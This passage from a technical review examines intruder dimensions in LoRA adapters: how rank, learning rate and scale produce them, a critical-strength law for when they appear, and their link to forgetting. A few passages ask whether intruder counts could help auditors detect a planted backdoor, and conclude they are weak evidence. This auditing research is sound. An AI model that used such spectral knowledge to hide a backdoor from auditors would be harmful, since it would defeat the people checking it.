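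Shuttleworth and colleagues also examined one very large adapter (r = 2048), trained on maths in LLaMA2-7B. It had no intruders, and its results closely resembled full fine-tuning's across the range of ε. They conclude that intruders begin to disappear once the rank is high enough for LoRA to behave like a high-rank update.

*The Intruder Threshold* covers many more models, using ε = 0.5 and k = 10. It reports the share of adapted matrices that contain at least one intruder, rather than the total number of intruders. The adapters below were all trained on maths data with α = 2r and the same learning rate.

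| Model | r = 16 | r = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 6% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 56% | 92% |

By comparison, full fine-tuning produced intruders in 0.0% of matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5% (one of 196) in Qwen2.5-7B. In these newer models, a high share of matrices with intruders therefore suggests an adapter, but a low share doesn't rule one out. Some adapters have intruders in nearly every matrix, while others have as few as a fully fine-tuned model.

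The share of matrices with intruders rises with rank in this table, whereas the RoBERTa counts fell. A likely reason is that the two studies set the learning rate differently. *The Intruder Threshold* used 0.0002 for every rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues kept α times the learning rate fixed at 0.0024. Since α was 2r, their learning rate fell from 0.0012 at r = 1 to about 0.00002 at r = 64. This low learning rate may partly explain why their high-rank RoBERTa adapters had few intruders.

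The r = 2048 result is harder to interpret because it comes from a single adapter on one dataset. It shows that a high-rank adapter can avoid intruders, but not that raising the rank will remove them. On Mistral-7B, the share of matrices with intruders rose from 49% at r = 8 to 91% at r = 256.

### Learning rate, α and the design of the adapter

The learning rate has a very large effect. *The Intruder Threshold* gives these results for Mistral-7B with r = 256, trained on the same maths data for the same number of steps:

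| Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

Halving the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0001 removed most of the intruders without making the model worse at maths. It solved 68.8% of 500 GSM8K problems at the lower rate and 64.6% at the higher one, a difference that could be noise. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that higher learning rates gave more intruders in RoBERTa adapters with r = 8, while accuracy after five epochs was similar.

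The scale α also affects whether intruders appear. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed α at 8 instead of setting it to 2r, RoBERTa adapters of every rank, including 64, had intruders. This is consistent with the lower effective rank of the updates trained with α = 8, since an update concentrated in fewer directions is more likely to produce a new leading singular direction.

Much of that concentration seems to come from multiplying B by A. If B and A each have singular values of 4 and 1, and their strong directions line up, the product has singular values of 16 and 1, so the ratio of strongest to weakest grows from 4 to 16. To test this, Shuttleworth and colleagues gave A random directions with all singular values equal to 1, froze it, and trained only B. The number of high-ranking intruders fell sharply.

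They also tested four variants of LoRA on MNLI:

- AdaLoRA adjusts how much rank each matrix gets during training.
- LoRA+ uses different learning rates for A and B.
- PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest singular directions of the original weights.
- VeRA keeps A and B random and fixed, and trains small vectors that rescale their outputs.

All four variants had intruders, though adapters of rank 64 tended to have very few. PiSSA had many, which makes sense because it is designed to change the strongest directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues had expected LoRA+ to have fewer than ordinary LoRA, reasoning that it effectively lowers the learning rate, but its results were nearly identical to those of ordinary LoRA with r = 1. Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA*, describe LoRA+ as training B at a rate 2 to 16 times higher, so there may have been little reason to expect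 fewer intruders. The results show that intruders are not limited to standard LoRA, but each variant ran on only one task with its default settings, which is too little evidence to rank them.

*The Intruder Threshold* tests two more variants, on Mistral-7B with r = 64. Standard LoRA had intruders in 66% of matrices, and DoRA, which treats the size and direction of the weights separately, had them in 64%. rsLoRA had them in 96%. It divides α by √r instead of r, so it multiplies its updates by a much larger factor at the same α.

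### Training length, data and random seed

Intruders develop gradually. Shuttleworth and colleagues followed one weight matrix through LoRA training and found that the intruder moved up the ranking as its singular value grew, and that its direction kept changing. An auditor who examines an early checkpoint might therefore find an intruder that has not yet reached the top ten.

When adapters with r = 8 were trained on subsets of MNLI of different sizes, the number of intruders also rose with the amount of data, then levelled off. Adapters with r = 1 ended up with similar counts whatever the size of the subset, perhaps because a single direction limits what they can add. The random starting values made almost no difference across five seeds. *The Intruder Threshold* found similar stability in Mamba-2.8b, a language model without attention, where three runs with different seeds had intruders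 in 45%, 45% and 44% of matrices.

The subject of the training data matters more than the seed. In Mistral-7B with r = 256, the share of matrices with intruders was 91% for maths, 79% for code, 68% for chat and 61% for summarisation. Wang, Gu and Huang (2025), in *VeFA*, also found that the number of intruders varied by task when they trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-large. Three of their six tasks had more intruders than the rest, which they think is because training for those three started from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on MNLI.

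That explanation fits what Shuttleworth and colleagues saw when they trained a model on six tasks in turn. Each round of LoRA training added new intruders, while full fine-tuning kept the original directions largely intact throughout. A high intruder count can therefore reflect several rounds of ordinary training. To tell which intruders came from a given round, an auditor needs the checkpoint from just before it.

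Wang and colleagues also found that layers with more intruders did not always have stronger ones. A layer with a moderate number could have intruders with large singular values, and the reverse also occurred. A count alone doesn't distinguish a barely noticeable intruder from a dominant one, so an auditor should also record the singular values.

### How ε and k affect the count

A direction counts as new, or as an intruder, if its cosine with every original direction is below the threshold ε. A lower ε therefore requires a direction to be more of a mixture of the original ones. At ε = 0.5, a single original direction can still account for almost a quarter of an intruder's squared length, so an intruder need not be close to perpendicular to all of the original directions.

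A high ε also counts ordinary rotations as intruders. If training blends two original directions equally, each resulting direction has a similarity of 0.71 with both originals. With ε = 0.9, both results would count as intruders even though training added nothing from outside the pair. In the 5 by 5 example, the count is 0 at ε = 0.45, 1 at ε = 0.5 and 2 at ε = 0.7. In real models, few directions count as intruders when ε is below about 0.15, according to *The Intruder Threshold*. An intruder count is therefore hard to interpret without its ε, but the contrast that Shuttleworth and colleagues found between LoRA and full fine-tuning does not depend on a single choice of ε.

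The choice of k is a bigger problem. Neighbouring singular values tend to be closer together further down the spectrum, so a small update can rotate their directions a long way. Suppose two directions have singular values of 1 and 0.99, and an update couples them with strength 0.05. Both directions turn by about 42 degrees, and the highest similarity between each new direction and the original ones falls to 0.74. When an update mixes hundreds of closely spaced directions, every similarity can fall below 0.5.

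Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed ε at 0.5 and increased k until it covered the whole matrix. In most cases, LoRA had more intruders than full fine-tuning at every k. But on some RoBERTa tasks, full fine-tuning had more than LoRA with r = 1 once k included the weakest 20% of directions. In LLaMA2-7B trained on programming exercises, the two methods produced very similar distributions of intruders across the matrix, which the researchers attribute to the large shift from ordinary language to code. The claim that full fine-tuning creates no intruders is therefore reliable only for the strongest directions.

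### What an intruder count says about training

Full fine-tuning almost never produced a high count of intruders among the top ten directions in these experiments, so a high count is good evidence of a strong, concentrated update. LoRA is the most common source of such updates, but someone who edited the weights directly could create intruders too, as the synthetic updates in *The Intruder Threshold* did without any training. A count of zero is much weaker evidence, because it fits full fine-tuning but also fits an adapter on Phi-4 with r = 16, or one on Mistral-7B with a low learning rate.

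Counting intruders requires the original weights, and an auditor who has those can identify an adapter more directly by computing ΔW and checking its rank. An update with only 16 singular values above rounding error almost certainly came from a low-rank method, whether or not it created intruders. Counting intruders might be more useful if a developer had merged an adapter and then fully fine-tuned the model, because the combined update would have a high rank. None of these experiments tested that case.

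An intruder count is even weaker evidence of what the training was for. None of these studies compared a model trained to have a hidden behaviour with a matched model trained without one. The researchers trained their own adapters on ordinary tasks such as maths, code and classification. On Mistral-7B, maths training alone produced intruders in anywhere from 0% to 100% of matrices, depending on the learning rate. An auditor could use the count as a sign of bad intent only if a backdoor shifted it in a way that was distinguishable from this variation.

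## How strong an update must be to create a new direction

An adapter with r = 256 can leave intruders in nearly every matrix of one model and in almost none of another's. Changing the learning rate within one model can have an equally large effect. Both results suggest that an intruder appears once the strongest direction of the update passes a threshold that differs between matrices.

Shuttleworth and colleagues roughly estimated that a rank-1 update in a random direction would create an intruder if its singular value exceeded the largest singular value of the original matrix. That strength is enough, but it can be more than necessary. In *The Intruder Threshold*, a July 2026 preprint, Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar of the Technical University of Munich calculate a critical strength for each matrix from its own singular values. An update below that strength leaves the largest singular values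 almost unchanged, while a stronger one produces a new leading singular value, separate from the rest, with a new direction.

### The exact equation

A rank-1 update has the form ΔW = θuvᵀ, where u is its output direction, v is its input direction (both of length 1) and θ is its only nonzero singular value. Let W₀ have singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, with output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ. A number λ above σ₁ is a singular value of W₀ + ΔW if and only if:

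(X(λ) − 1/θ)² = Φᵤ(λ) Φᵥ(λ)

The three functions describe how the update lines up with the original directions:

- Φᵤ(λ) = Σ (u·uᵢ)² λ / (λ² − σᵢ²)
- Φᵥ(λ) = Σ (v·vᵢ)² λ / (λ² − σᵢ²) + ‖v⊥‖² / λ
- X(λ) = Σ (u·uᵢ)(v·vᵢ) σᵢ / (λ² − σᵢ²)

Here u·uᵢ is the cosine similarity between u and uᵢ, and v⊥ is the part of v orthogonal to every vᵢ, which is zero when W₀ is square. The formulas assume that W₀ has at least as many columns as rows. If it has fewer, they apply to its transpose. Mathematicians call this kind of condition a secular equation.

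The equation reproduces both of the 5 by 5 examples from the discussion of intruders, where W₀ has 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal. If the update lies exactly along the strongest original pair of directions, the solution is λ = σ₁ + θ. Adding 20 to the top-left entry therefore gives 5 + 20 = 25 and creates no new direction. Adding 4 to every entry also gives θ = 20, but now every squared cosine is 1/5, and the equation reduces to:

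(1/5) Σ 1/(λ − σᵢ) = 1/20

The solution above 5 is λ = 23.1, which matches the largest singular value from the SVD. Xie and Alanwar also checked the equation on real adapters and found errors of at most about 0.1%.

### Assuming a generic direction

The exact equation requires u and v, which nobody knows until the adapter has finished training. To find a threshold from W₀ alone, Xie and Alanwar assume that the update points in a generic direction, one no more aligned with the original directions than a random direction would be.

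This simplifies all three functions. A random direction in a large space has about the same squared cosine with every original direction, so the squared cosines in Φᵤ and Φᵥ can be replaced by their average. The products (u·uᵢ)(v·vᵢ) in X are positive about as often as negative, so they nearly cancel and X is close to zero. Only the original singular values remain:

- φ(λ) = (1/p) Σ λ / (λ² − σᵢ²)
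- D(λ) = φ(λ) × [cφ(λ) + (1 − c)/λ]

Here p is the number of singular values, which equals the matrix's shorter side, and c is the shorter side divided by the longer one. A square matrix has c = 1, so D is just φ squared. The secular equation becomes:

D(λ) = 1/θ²

The threshold comes from the shape of D. Every term in φ gets smaller as λ moves further above σ₁, so D is largest at the top of the original spectrum and falls from there. For a weak update, 1/θ² is larger than any value D takes, and the equation has no solution above σ₁. The critical strength θ̄ is the value of θ at which a solution first appears:

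θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀)

where z₀ is a point just above σ₁.

An adapter's strongest direction has strength γσ₁(BA), where γ = α/r and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. If s is a factor that multiplies the whole trained update, the adapter should reach the threshold at:

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

The developer deploys the adapter at s = 1. If s* = 2, the update would have to be twice as strong to create a new leading direction, and if s* = 0.5, half its strength would have been enough. Anyone with W₀ can compute θ̄ before training starts, but s* also depends on the trained adapter.

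*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves the condition D(λ) = 1/θ² in the limit of very large matrices, for updates that have a fixed rank and random directions independent of the matrix. A real adapter doesn't meet these assumptions. Its directions come from training on top of W₀, so they depend on it, and a rank of 256 is not negligible in a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The theorem's prediction therefore has to be tested on real adapters.

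### A random matrix worked by hand

Take a large square matrix with n rows whose entries are independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give D for this case, and its square root is:

φ(λ) = (λ − √(λ² − 4)) / 2

At λ = 2, the top of the spectrum, φ and D are both 1, so the critical strength is 1, half of what Shuttleworth and colleagues' condition would require. For an update of strength θ > 1, the solution to φ(λ) = 1/θ is λ = θ + 1/θ. An update of strength 1.5 therefore gives a new singular value of 1.5 + 0.67, or about 2.17.

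The theorem also gives the similarity between the new leading direction and the update's own direction, which is √(1 − 1/θ²) above the threshold:

| Strength of the update (θ) | Largest singular value after the update | Similarity to the update's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

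At θ = 1.5, the new direction blends the update's direction with many original ones. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, its similarity to even the strongest original direction would typically be only about 0.07, so it would easily count as an intruder at ε = 0.5. The update that creates it is small, with a Frobenius norm of 1.5, or 2.3% of the original matrix's norm of about 64.

If the same energy (the sum of the squared singular values) is spread over 100 equal directions, each gets 1.5²/100 = 0.0225 and has a strength of √0.0225 = 0.15, far below the threshold. Even with only three equal directions, each would have a strength of 0.87, still below the threshold. An update spread evenly over 100 directions would need a norm above 10 for any of them to exceed it.

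An auditor who has the original matrix W₀ can still recover an update below the threshold, because the threshold applies only to the spectrum of W₀ + ΔW. For example, a rank-1 update of strength 0.9 leaves the largest singular value of this random matrix at 2, but subtracting W₀ leaves a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 0.9.

### Finding the top of a real spectrum

The theorem assumes a continuous spread of singular values, but a real matrix has only finitely many. As λ approaches σ₁ from above, the first term in φ grows without limit, so evaluating D exactly at σ₁ would give a critical strength of zero for every matrix. Xie and Alanwar therefore evaluate D slightly above σ₁, at z₀ = σ₁(1 + δ), where δ is a small number they have to choose.

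They tested how much this choice matters by varying δ from 0.0001 to 0.03. In five of their base models, the largest value of θ̄ for a matrix was typically 2.2 to 2.4 times the smallest. In two others the ratio was between 3.4 and 4.3. They had decided in advance to abandon the study if the median ratio exceeded 10. They say the law has no fitted parameters, which is fair, since they did not tune δ to match the results. But the choice of δ can still change a typical prediction by more than a factor of two, the largest error they count as acceptable.

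Isolated large singular values can also make the predicted strength too high. In one type of attention matrix in OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, σ₁ is 3.7 times the top of the main body of the spectrum. Intruders in these matrices typically appeared at about a third of the predicted strength, partly because a new direction only has to enter the top ten to be counted, not overtake the few unusually large values. Xie and Alanwar therefore computed another version of θ̄ that ignores isolated values and starts from the top of the main body, but kept the version based on σ₁ as their primary prediction.

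### Testing the prediction on trained adapters

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on seven base models, with ranks of 16 and 256, mostly on maths. They then multiplied each trained update by 25 values of s, covering a hundredfold range, and recorded the first value at which an intruder appeared among the top ten directions, with ε = 0.5. This gave 9,840 comparisons between a measured threshold and a predicted one. (The preprint counts these as "layer scans", but each is a scan of one weight matrix.)

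The prediction was within a factor of two of the measurement for 82% of the matrices, above the 70% the researchers had set as the minimum for success. They also required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and measured thresholds, to check whether the law ranks the matrices of an adapter in the right order. The average was 0.66, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (0.58 to 0.74) fell just short. For OLMoE-1B-7B, 98% to 99% of predictions were within a factor of two, but for OLMo-2-7B only 70% to 71% were, and the rank correlation was below 0.4.

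The law also distinguished matrices that had intruders at deployment from those that did not. The mean AUC was 0.89 across the 14 adapters that had both kinds of matrix, where chance would give 0.5. The AUC here is the probability that the law ranks a random matrix with an intruder higher, relative to its threshold, than a random matrix without one.

The 82% figure is less impressive than it looks, because thresholds within an adapter are so close together that a factor of two is an easy target. Predicting the median of an adapter's measured thresholds for every matrix would give an answer within a factor of two 83% of the time. This "oracle constant" is useless as a forecast, because it needs the measurements first, and it can't rank matrices. Xie and Alanwar accept that the target is easy and describe the 82% as the weakest of their results.

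The rank correlation also needs caution, because Shuttleworth and colleagues' simple condition, which uses σ₁ in place of θ̄, was slightly better than the primary version of the law at predicting which matrices get intruders first, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The simple condition was worse at predicting the strength at which intruders appear, and was within a factor of two for only 71% of matrices.

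Xie and Alanwar got much better predictions by taking the geometric mean of the two thresholds, one starting from σ₁ and the other from the main body of the spectrum. On their own adapters, this combined version put 98% of predictions within a factor of two, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They chose it after seeing results from those adapters, so six adapters trained and published by other developers are a fairer test. These had ranks of 16 to 64 and included a Bengali instruction adapter and one for medical questions. The combined version was within a factor of two for 99.7% of their matrices, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The primary version was within a factor of two for 81%, with a rank correlation of 0.74, about the same as on the researchers' own adapters.

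Further tests covered eight more base models, other tasks, and a range of ranks and learning rates. In each group, between 80% and 96% of the primary version's predictions were within a factor of two. The results also did not depend much on ε, and met both original targets for every value from 0.25 to 0.70.

None of this guarantees how a particular matrix will behave. Classical perturbation theory can prove that an update won't rotate a group of leading directions far if the update is smaller than half the gap between the group's smallest singular value and the next one. Xie and Alanwar had hoped that at least 30% of the matrices would meet this condition, but none did, because the gaps in real weight matrices are too small.

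### Why intruders arrive early

Real intruders usually appeared at weaker updates than the law predicted. The measured threshold was typically lower by a factor of 1.2 on Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 on Llama and OLMo-2, and it was below the prediction for 22 of 24 adapters. The scan can only have understated this gap, because it recorded each intruder at the first tested value of s after it appeared.

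Part of the reason is that trained updates do not point in generic directions. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the assumed squared cosines with measured ones for the strongest direction of each update, the typical ratio of measured to predicted threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90. The rest is mostly because an adapter has up to r directions, and any of them can be the first to create an intruder. Allowing for all of them raised the ratio to 0.95. Including the X term, which the generic assumption sets to zero, made the predictions worse. The term was positive in 50.0% of cases.

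The basic law's errors add up when predicting how many matrices will have intruders. For Mistral-7B adapters with ranks from 8 to 256, it predicted intruders in 26% to 55% of matrices, but 49% to 91% had them. Across all the Mistral adapters, half the matrices had intruders by the time the strongest direction reached 0.61 of the critical strength. The law therefore can't reliably rule out intruders in a matrix just below its threshold. An auditor who has the original weights and the adapter would do better to count the intruders directly.

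The synthetic updates on Qwen matrices show what happens when the directions really are random. Each update had a norm of twice the critical strength. When all the energy was in one random direction, intruders should have appeared at s = 0.5, and the median was 0.500. When the energy was spread over 16 random directions, each had a quarter of the strength, so intruders should have appeared at four times that value of s. They appeared at three times that value, because only one of the 16 directions had to cross the critical strength for an intruder to appear. Updates aligned with original directions created no intruders, so these tests help to show that the intruder criterion measures strength in a direction unlike the original ones. They are not evidence about how trained updates behave or what any update teaches a model.

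### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for the same number of steps as the adapters. The updates had participation ratios of about 385 for Qwen and 345 for Llama. To compare each update with the threshold, they removed the part that lay along the strongest original directions and took the largest singular value of what was left. The median of these values was 0.005 times the threshold in Qwen and 0.008 times in Llama, and all 420 matrices were below it.

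Xie and Alanwar conclude that LoRA creates intruders and full fine-tuning does not because LoRA's updates are concentrated and full fine-tuning's are diffuse. That is probably the main reason, but it can't be the only one. Spreading an update's energy evenly over 385 directions reduces its largest singular value by a factor of √385, or about 20, but the measured values were less than a hundredth of the threshold. The full fine-tuning updates must also have been smaller overall, or much of their strength must have lain along the original directions that the researchers had removed. Smaller updates would be unsurprising, since full fine-tuning works best with a learning rate about a tenth of LoRA's.

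One Qwen matrix had an intruder after full fine-tuning, even though its update was far below the threshold. The law doesn't explain this, but closely spaced original directions may have mixed together.

A diffuse update can also have a fairly strong leading direction. With a participation ratio of 385, the leading direction can hold anywhere from 0.3% to 5% of the energy. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares an update from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, with the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The two were nearly identical when measured by the number of singular values above 1% of the largest, at 97% and 99.6% of full rank. But the update's leading direction held 4.2% of its energy, 6.6 times the share in the random difference. An update's spread therefore doesn't determine whether it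 crosses the threshold, so an auditor also needs its largest singular value.

An update below the critical strength can still change some of the original directions, because the critical strength is a prediction about only the top of the spectrum. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) compares all the input directions in three feed-forward matrices before and after training, not only the top ten. By a strict standard, about 96% or more of the directions after LoRA had no close match among the original ones. The share was only slightly lower when training could change every weight in those matrices.

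### Adapters that leave no intruders

The wide differences between models also appear in less common designs. Xie and Alanwar found these intruder shares for adapters with r = 256, trained on maths and tested at deployment strength:

| Model | Type | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Transformer | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Mixture of experts | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Transformer | 3% |
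| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Mixture of experts | 5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 19% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | 38% |
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 45% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Transformer | 91% |

Transformers are the usual design for language models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative feed-forward networks and uses only a few for each token, while a state-space model processes text without attention. The type of model doesn't explain the differences, since the highest share and one of the two lowest both come from ordinary transformers. Repeating the OLMo-2 training with two other random seeds gave 1% each time.

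The measured thresholds fit these shares. In the Mistral adapter, intruders typically appeared at 0.65 of deployment strength, so most matrices had crossed their thresholds by deployment. In the Mamba-2.8b adapter, the median threshold was 1.00, and just under half of the matrices had intruders. An OLMo-2 adapter with r = 16 would have needed to be 4.78 times stronger to reach its median threshold. Thresholds also differ within a model. In OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each layer, the highest threshold in a single layer could be 2.6 times the lowest.

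The training settings change the strength of the update but not θ̄. Halving the learning rate for Mistral raised its median threshold from 0.65 to 1.49 times the deployment strength, which explains why most of its intruders disappeared. Raising the rank from 8 to 256 at a fixed learning rate increased the leading direction's strength from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median critical strength. Rank therefore seems to matter here mainly because it changed the leading direction's strength.

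An update creates no intruders if it is too weak, too diffuse or too closely aligned with the original directions. Finding none is therefore weak evidence of how or why a developer trained a model.

### How far to trust the law

The main evidence comes from one recent preprint, and no independent group appears to have replicated it. Xie and Alanwar describe parts of the study as pre-registered, by which they mean that they wrote the targets into their analysis code before running the scans. They did not use an outside registry, so readers have to take their word for the order. They trained nearly all their adapters with α = 2r, and tested five of the seven original base models only on maths. The preprint also gives the wrong co-authors for the paper that discovered intruder dimensions, which is a small error but a reason for someone else to check the numbers.

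Related work supports some of the ideas behind the law but doesn't test it. *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (2026) uses the same theory to decide which parts of an adapter's update stand out from a random baseline. Its test applies to the spectrum of ΔW, and a component that stands out there could still be too weak to create a new leading direction in W₀ + ΔW. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) introduces a training method that caps an adapter's singular values at a limit based on the spectrum of the original weights. It also assumes that an update's strength relative to W₀ matters, but it doesn't predict when intruders will appear.

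*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a rank-1 adapter on a single attention layer trained on synthetic data. It calculates how closely the adapter's direction will match the correct one, given the amount of training data and the quality of the original training. The theory treats the update as learned, whereas the critical-strength law assumes its direction is random. But it applies to an idealised layer and does not provide thresholds for the matrices of a real language model.

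A convincing replication would use other base models and training recipes, and would fix the combined version of the threshold in advance. It would also compare the law with the simple rule based on σ₁, which ranked matrices slightly better than the primary version in the original tests.

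## How new directions affect forgetting and the removal of planted behaviour

An update that passes the critical strength matters to a model's users only if the new direction changes what the model can do. Shuttleworth and colleagues argue that it does, and that intruder dimensions cause much of LoRA's forgetting. Forgetting also matters for safety, because removing a backdoor by further training requires the model to forget it.

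### Intruders and forgetting increase together

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa adapters on MNLI at several learning rates and recorded the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting after each epoch. The rank correlation between the two was 0.971, where 1 would mean that both ranked the checkpoints identically. For the LLaMA2-7B models it was 0.59. The number of intruders had no statistically significant correlation with test accuracy in either model.

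These correlations can't establish that intruders cause forgetting. A higher learning rate or a longer run makes the whole update stronger, which could increase both independently. The samples are also small. The reported p-values imply about 15 checkpoints for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

### Weakening one intruder per matrix

A better test is to change the intruders after training and leave everything else alone. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the strongest intruder in each matrix that had one and rescaled it:

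W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its output and input directions. Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, λ = 0.3 leaves the intruder at 30% of its strength, and λ = 0 removes it. The table gives results for LLaMA2-7B after instruction tuning, as percentage changes from the unmodified fine-tuned model. "Forgetting" is the rise in loss on pretraining-style text that fine-tuning caused.

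| Data and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, r = 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Maths, r = 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Maths, r = 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code, r = 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, r = 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| Code, r = 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

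The researchers highlight the best result at λ = 0.3, where forgetting fell by a third and accuracy by 0.1%. With the same rescaling, the r = 16 maths adapter lost 15% of its accuracy, so some intruders hold much of what the model learned. Milder rescaling reduced accuracy only slightly in every case, but it removed as little as 4% of the forgetting.

Shrinking an intruder usually weakens part of the original matrix as well as part of the update, because the intruder blends the two. With a rank-1 RoBERTa adapter on MNLI, shrinking the intruder further, by lowering λ from 0.3 to 0.1, increased the loss of accuracy from 8.3% to 18.7% and made the reduction in forgetting slightly smaller.

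As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues rescaled a neighbouring direction instead of the intruder, using RoBERTa on three tasks with adapters of ranks 1 and 8. The neighbouring direction was inherited from the original matrix and had a similar singular value. Shrinking the inherited direction sharply increased forgetting and reduced accuracy more than shrinking the intruder did. Strengthening an intruder by half left accuracy roughly unchanged and increased forgetting.

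The control shows that weakening a strong direction does not always help a model, but it leaves open whether intruders are harmful because their directions are new. Shrinking an intruder moves the matrix part of the way back towards W₀, while shrinking an ordinary direction moves it further away. We would therefore expect opposite effects even if new directions were no worse than other changes of the same size. A stricter control would undo an equally large part of the update that did not create an intruder.

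### When LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning

Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning depends on the training settings. In the MNLI experiment, adapters trained at high learning rates forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Fixing α at 8 instead of setting it to 2r gave high-rank adapters more intruders and made them forget more.

The advantage also disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter after each one. Before testing the model on a task, they retrained only the final classification layer for it, so a lower score meant the rest of the model had lost information useful for that task. LoRA and full fine-tuning started with similar scores on the first task, but performance on earlier tasks fell faster with adapters of every rank than with full fine-tuning. The lowest ranks had the most intruders and the largest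 losses. The researchers attribute this to intruders accumulating with each merge, but they did not test this by rescaling the intruders in these models.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for BERT-base, an older model of similar design. Over five runs, full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6. Full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so it must have learned the tasks much better initially, and the LoRA models had less to lose. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested forgetting more fairly by comparing models that had reached similar accuracy, though their test covers only one small model and one order of tasks.

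A developer who plans several rounds of training therefore can't assume that adapters will protect earlier abilities. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task, which prevents new directions from accumulating.

### Equal-sized updates above and below the threshold

*The Intruder Threshold* controls for update size in one experiment. Xie and Alanwar divided an adapter's matrices into those predicted to be above their critical strength and those predicted to be below it. They applied the update to one group at a time, matching the total Frobenius norm between groups, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better.

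For the Mistral adapter with r = 256, at twice its deployed strength, the matrices above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while those below it raised perplexity only to 39. Xie and Alanwar call this 240-fold difference conservative, because matching the norms pushed some of the latter matrices past their own thresholds.

The comparison is very uneven because 221 of the Mistral adapter's 224 matrices were above the threshold and only three were below it. Changes throughout a network can compound from layer to layer in a way that changes to three matrices cannot, whatever their norm. Perplexity also exaggerates the gap because it grows exponentially with log loss. Measured in log loss, the 221 matrices did about 3.6 times as much damage as the other three.

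At four times deployed strength, the split on Qwen was more balanced, with 143 matrices above the threshold and 53 below. Perplexity rose by 4.20 for the first group and 2.69 for the second, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio on Llama was about 1.5. These are better estimates of the effect of crossing the threshold, which is modest, since updates below it raised perplexity about two thirds as much as equally large updates above it.

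Xie and Alanwar also increased the strength of 16 whole adapters until perplexity was 1.5 times that of the original model. Adapters whose matrices needed stronger updates before intruders appeared also needed stronger updates to reach this perplexity, with a rank correlation of 0.86. They typically reached it at 1.4 times the strength at which half the matrices had intruders. This ratio was less consistent in the second batch of models, and was only 0.28 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.42 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both with r = 16. Serious forgetting can evidently begin while most matrices have no intruders.

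### New direction or strong update

Halving the learning rate for Mistral, which removed most of its intruders, also removed most of its forgetting. WikiText-2 perplexity rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71. Accuracy on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, fell from 62.6% before fine-tuning to 53.4% at the original rate, but only to 59.0% at the halved rate. The lower rate caused no loss on maths, so it is useful for anyone training a Mistral adapter. But it changes the whole update as well as the intruders, so this result doesn't isolate their effect on forgetting.

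Halving the learning rate also cut the Qwen adapter's forgetting, from 0.35 to 0.14, even though few of its matrices had intruders at the original rate. That is a 60% reduction, compared with 76% for Mistral. The amounts are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that weakening an update reduces forgetting whether or not the original update had created many intruders.

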